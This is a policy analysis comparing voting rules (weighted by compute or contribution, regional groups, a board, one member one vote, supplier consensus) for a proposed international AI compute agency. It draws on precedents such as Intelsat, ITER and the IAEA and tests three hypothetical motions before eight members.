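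Under Intelsat's interim rules, which applied from 1964 to 1973, the United States needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent of the votes for the main decisions, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. To deal with delay, the rules took the unusual step of lowering this requirement to 8.5 per cent after 60 days for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, which the United States could reach without European votes, Forethought reports.

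ITER, the fusion reactor that seven members are building in France, also weights votes by contribution. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) requires members to seek consensus first and take a weighted vote only if that fails. Europe contributes 45.6 per cent of the cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States contribute 9.1 per cent each, according to Forethought. Europe's share will fall to 34 per cent once the reactor is operating, according to a document from the Austrian Parliament.

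But ITER's council needs unanimity, not a weighted vote, for its most sensitive decisions. These include admitting a member, setting the total budget, changing how members share the cost, adopting the voting weights, and proposing equipment or technology for international export control lists. This suggests that governments that accept weighted votes on running a project may still insist on a veto over security.

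Contributions are easy to measure when members pay in cash. ITER members also contribute components, and they agreed on values for these in advance. An AI agency that accepted chips as contributions would need a similar price list, so its members would again have to argue about what a chip is worth. Allocating votes by contribution avoids dividing members into camps and gives them no votes for chips they keep for themselves, but it does not address chokepoints.

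Intelsat's later history suggests that votes based on investment may not suit an agency that only supervises. Investment determined votes in the part of Intelsat that ran the business. In 2001 Intelsat's satellites passed to a private company, and an intergovernmental body, ITSO, stayed on to supervise the company's public obligations. In ITSO's assembly, each government has one vote. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) gives the rule for important decisions as two thirds of the governments present and voting.

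### One member, one vote

The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It would create an agency to prevent the development of superintelligence. Each member would have one vote in a conference of all members. A 15-seat Executive Council would make the main decisions. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold five seats, and the conference would elect members to the other ten, taking geography into account.

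Council members would also have one vote each, and the permanent members would have no veto. Members would first try to reach consensus. If they had not reached it within 24 hours, they would decide by simple majority, including on whether to approve a surprise inspection. Appointing or recalling the director-general would require a two-thirds majority. With a quorum of ten, six votes could be enough to change a limit on AI training.

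The director-general could lower a training limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This deals with the danger that a limit becomes less effective while members argue, but it gives one official a power that few governments have given an international civil servant.

Equal votes would not require measuring countries' trade or dividing them into exporters and importers, and would not reward countries for building production capacity. They would also give no extra weight to countries that control chokepoints in the supply chain. France, Russia and the United Kingdom would have guaranteed seats, while Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to win election.

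Scher and colleagues use much of the same text but a very different voting rule. Their council consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, and either country can veto the agency's technical body. Only council members pay for the regular budget. Scher and colleagues don't count on Taiwan joining, and suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections. The two drafts limit the same things but differ on whether the strongest countries can be outvoted, which suggests that the aim of limiting AI does not by itself determine the voting rule.

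### Consensus among suppliers, and the Secure Chips Agreement

A group of suppliers can also decide by consensus, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does. Of the eight members, five are suppliers in the chain that runs through TSMC: the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union. Each would have a veto, so nobody would have to calculate how much the others depend on ASML. A group made up only of sellers would not have to balance votes between sellers and buyers, but buyers would have no say.

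The fullest plan of this type is Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, under which advanced AI chips would be sold only to countries that comply with an AI agency's safeguards. He models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids members to export nuclear material to most countries unless IAEA safeguards apply to the material. He estimates that fewer than one in 400,000 chips are of this kind, so the restriction would leave nearly all of the chip trade unaffected.

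The agreement would develop in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity and an entry in a registry.
2. Sellers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors check a random sample.
3. Manufacturers build security features into new chips, such as a way to confirm where a chip is.
4. Members withhold chips from countries that do not take part in the agency.

The plan specifies no votes. It makes everything depend on whether a country complies with the safeguards, but does not specify who decides this or by what majority. If the agency's members decide, they need one of the other rules in this comparison. If the suppliers decide, a single supplier could keep a country out. Even a favourable vote might not get a country its chips, because the agreement would set out when members may sell without obliging them to.

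One possible hardware feature comes close to a voting rule. With it, a set of chips would begin a large training run only after every party had approved the run with a cryptographic signature. Belfield compares this to distributing a veto. A government could then enforce its refusal without sending inspectors, but only on chips that had the feature.

He expects critics to say the agreement would divide the world unfairly, as they say the nuclear treaty does. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many advanced chips, might resent the conditions. On China, he argues that the present export controls cut it off, whereas his agreement would give it a way to regain access.

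### Three motions before the same eight members

The test below puts three motions to the eight members under each rule. The preferences are assumptions, chosen so that different members object each time:

- **Lower the cap on training runs.** The United States votes against because it has the most compute to restrict, and Taiwan because it fears losing chip orders. The other six vote for.
- **Inspect a large data centre in China.** China votes against. So do Malaysia and Singapore, which worry that inspectors will next visit data centres that Chinese companies rent there. The other five vote for.
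- **Admit India as a new chip producer.** China votes against, as it does in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and South Korea fears a subsidised competitor. The other six vote for.

The fixed baseline uses the earlier votes by installed compute, which give the United States 400 votes, China 207 and each of the others about 66. The five groups follow the seabed rule, so a decision needs the agreement of at least six of the eight members and fails if a majority of any group opposes it.

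The IAEA-style board has five seats. The United States, China and Taiwan hold three of them because they are the most advanced members, and the full membership has elected the European Union and Malaysia to the other two. As at the IAEA, a majority of the board and then a majority of the full membership must approve each new member.

For votes by contribution, the United States is assumed to pay 44 per cent of the budget and the other members 8 per cent each, roughly the pattern at ITER. Decisions need two thirds of the votes, except admission, which must be unanimous. With equal votes, decisions need a simple majority, as in the draft treaty.

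| Rule | Lower the cap | Inspect in China | Admit India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (667 of 1,000 votes) | Fails with 534; the United States can block alone | Fails with 662; China, Malaysia and Singapore block together | Passes with 728 |
| Five groups (6 of 8 members, no group against) | Fails; the United States can block alone | Fails; China can block alone, and so can Malaysia and Singapore together | Fails; China can block alone |
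| Board of five (3 votes) | Passes 3–2 | Passes 3–2 | Passes 4–1, then 6–2 |
| Votes by contribution (two thirds; unanimity to admit) | Fails with 48%; the United States can block alone | Passes with 76% | Fails; China or South Korea can block alone |
| One member, one vote (5 of 8) | Passes 6–2 | Passes 5–3 | Passes 6–2 |
| Consensus of five suppliers | Fails; the United States or Taiwan can block alone | Passes 5–0, but China is outside the group | Fails; South Korea can block alone |

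The five groups protect so many interests that none of the three motions passes. All three pass under the board and under equal votes, but a rule that passes more motions is not necessarily better. The United States might never join an agency in which six members with 28 per cent of the compute or less could restrict it.

Under the fixed baseline, the motion for an inspection fails by five votes. If China's share of compute were 9 per cent instead of 10, and the six smaller members shared the difference, the motion would pass with 676 votes. Freezing the figures would make the effect of that one-point difference on voting permanent.

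A simpler change would be to stop a member from voting on its own inspection, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Without China's 207 votes, the inspection would need 529 of the remaining 793, so 662 would be enough. This rule would matter even more for inspecting a data centre in the United States, which could otherwise use its 400 votes to keep inspectors out. It would not be enough to get the inspection approved under the five groups, because Malaysia and Singapore could still block it together.

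If the fixed baseline used a falling threshold like Intelsat's, requiring two thirds at first but only a simple majority after 60 days, 534 votes would be enough to lower the cap over American objections. The same change would not help with votes by contribution, because the supporters have only 48 per cent. Drafters would probably have to negotiate such a clause as hard as the votes themselves.

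The result of the board's vote depends on who wins the elected seats. If Malaysia and Singapore held both, the inspection would fail 3–2. Governments would campaign for board seats with particular inspections in mind, much as the IAEA's members have argued over seats since 1957.

An agency can use different voting rules for different decisions. The IAEA and ITER both require broader agreement for some decisions than for others. An AI agency could likewise use a simple majority to approve inspections, which its members accept when they join, and allow vetoes only on changes to the cap.

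### How governments already decide about chips

Governments have met regularly to discuss semiconductors for more than two decades, and these meetings do not use weighted votes. After the US–Japan chip agreement expired in 1996, the two countries' industry associations founded the World Semiconductor Council. Associations from South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and China joined later. An association could join only if its government had removed its semiconductor tariffs or promised to do so quickly.

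The council works by consensus and sends recommendations to a yearly Governments/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors. Six of the eight members in the example take part: the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, China and Taiwan. Because the meeting's name includes "Authorities", Taiwan can attend alongside China, as Chinese Taipei. The meeting also works by consensus, so no participant has had to calculate its share of the industry.

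This arrangement has produced results on trade. In 2006, for example, five of the six participants, all except China, abolished tariffs on packages that contain several chips. But the governments meet to discuss matters such as tariffs, subsidies and customs rules, on which any government that disagrees can do nothing. They have never had to restrict how much computing anyone does. The arrangement is a useful model for bringing the right governments together, but not for making them accept a limit.

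The World Trade Organization's Information Technology Agreement used shares of trade only to decide when it would take effect. In December 1996, 29 governments agreed to abolish tariffs on computers, chips and related goods. The cuts would begin only if participants covering about 90 per cent of world trade in these products accepted the agreement by 1 April 1997. The original 29 covered about 83 per cent. More governments joined before the deadline, the total passed 90 per cent and the cuts began that July.

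Participants wanted the threshold because they had to give the lower tariffs to every WTO member, including those that kept their own tariffs. They did not want to open their markets while large traders stayed outside. Countries that limit AI training would have the same worry about outsiders who kept building.

A threshold needs much less precise figures than a voting formula. Officials had to estimate one total, once, and the text used the word "approximately". An error could delay the agreement's start, but it could not give any government extra power for years afterwards, because a participant's share of trade gave it no additional votes.

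An AI treaty could start in the same way, once its members held a set share of the world's AI compute. Whether it could start might still depend on which figures it used. According to Epoch AI's estimate of where chips ended up, China has about 10 per cent, so the other countries together could just reach a threshold of 90 per cent without it. The figures for known computing clusters put China's share at 15 per cent, which would make its membership essential. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the treaty could start without China on either set of figures, but not without the United States.

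A country whose membership is essential can also ask for something in return. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only once the industrial countries that had joined accounted for 55 per cent of all industrial countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States withdrew, it could not take effect without Russia. Russia did not ratify until 2004, and in the meantime it won European support for joining the WTO.

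Drafters could avoid measurement by naming the countries that must join. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does this with a list of 44 states. Governments adopted it in 1996, but it is still not in force because several of the 44 have not ratified it.
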